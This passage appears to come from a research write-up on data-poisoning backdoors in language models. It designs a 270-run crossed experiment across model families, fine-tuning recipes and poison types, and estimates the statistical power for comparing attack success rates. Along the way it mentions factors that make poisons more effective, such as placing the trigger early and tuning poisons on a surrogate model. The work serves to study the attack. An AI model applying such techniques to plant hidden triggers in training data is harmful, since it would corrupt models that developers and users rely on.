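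Small details of how the poisons are written also matter. In Sun and colleagues' 1,000-word poems, a planted year appeared in 13.2% of Qwen-2-7B's answers when its position in the poisoned poems was random, and in 45.6% when it was in the first fifth of each one.

These biases probably make published rates too high for a typical first attempt on an unfamiliar model and too low for an attacker who can test many versions.

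### A crossed experiment with 270 runs

To test whether the lighthouse poison's effect depends more on the model family or the fine-tuning recipe, and whether tuning the poison helps, researchers could take one model from each of six families, preferably including a mixture of experts. They could use three recipes: SFT with LoRA, full-weight SFT, and SFT with LoRA followed by DPO on clean comparisons.

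They also use three types of poison, with the same number of examples in each set. One type is a random selection from a pool of rhyming answers. Another is a selection from the same pool, tuned on a surrogate from a seventh family. The third consists of rhymes written by another language model. With five seeds for each combination, the number of runs is

$$6 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 = 270$$

Clean-trained controls add only 90 more runs, because the three types of poison can share them. Each seed should use a new poison set, and every model family and recipe should train on the same sets. Otherwise, a family could look vulnerable only because it was trained on an unusually effective set.

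Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the ASR between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two averages of $n$ runs each, at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about

$$2.8\, s \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Sun and colleagues report that results varied by less than 7 points overall between their random selections of data, but by as much as 16 points for single versions of the attack. The table uses both figures, on the assumption that the runs are independent.

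| Comparison | Runs in each average | Detectable difference, $s = 7$ | Detectable difference, $s = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two families, with one recipe and one type of poison | 5 | 12 points | 28 points |
| Tuned and untuned poisons in one family | 15 | 7 points | 16 points |
| Two families, over all recipes and poisons | 45 | 4 points | 9 points |
| Two recipes, over all families and poisons | 90 | 3 points | 7 points |
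| Effect of a recipe in one family and in another | 15, in four averages | 10 points | 23 points |

Five seeds are enough to detect large differences between two models, but not to rank models that differ by 5 or 10 points. The crossed design provides more information from the same runs because it uses each run in several comparisons.

The last row covers whether the effect of changing the recipe differs between model families. In Sun and colleagues' results, including the questions in the loss lowered the ASR by 25.5 points more in Qwen than in Gemma, a gap that this design could detect even with the wider spread. Switching from LoRA on the attention layers to full fine-tuning lowered the ASR by 12.9 points more in Llama than in Gemma, which the design could detect only with the narrower spread.

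The comparison of tuned and untuned poisons is weaker than the table suggests, because each type's 90 runs across all families and recipes use only five poison sets. If 82% of random sets fail, as in Muhamed and colleagues' refusal test, all five would fail 37% of the time, and tuning would look better than it is. Researchers interested mainly in tuning should use more sets, even if they have to drop a recipe.

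The spread can also be far wider than 16 points when the dose is close to the minimum that works. With the file-path trigger, the three runs of Hu and colleagues' largest model had a standard deviation of 48 points after pretraining. With that much variation, five seeds in each group could detect only a difference of more than 80 points. Testing several doses and publishing every run instead of just the average would help.

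Six families give 15 pairs to compare, so a difference of a few points in one pair could easily be chance unless the researchers set a stricter threshold. Testing a second model in each family would do more than running extra seeds to separate the effect of the family from that of a single model.

The fine-tuning experiment would need only modest compute. Sun and colleagues' study took about 550 runs and 275 hours on a single high-end GPU, or half an hour per run. At that rate, the 270 poisoned runs and 90 controls would take 180 hours, though runs with full fine-tuning or DPO would take somewhat longer. A similar experiment on pretraining would require training hundreds of models from scratch, many times the 72 that Souly and colleagues trained.
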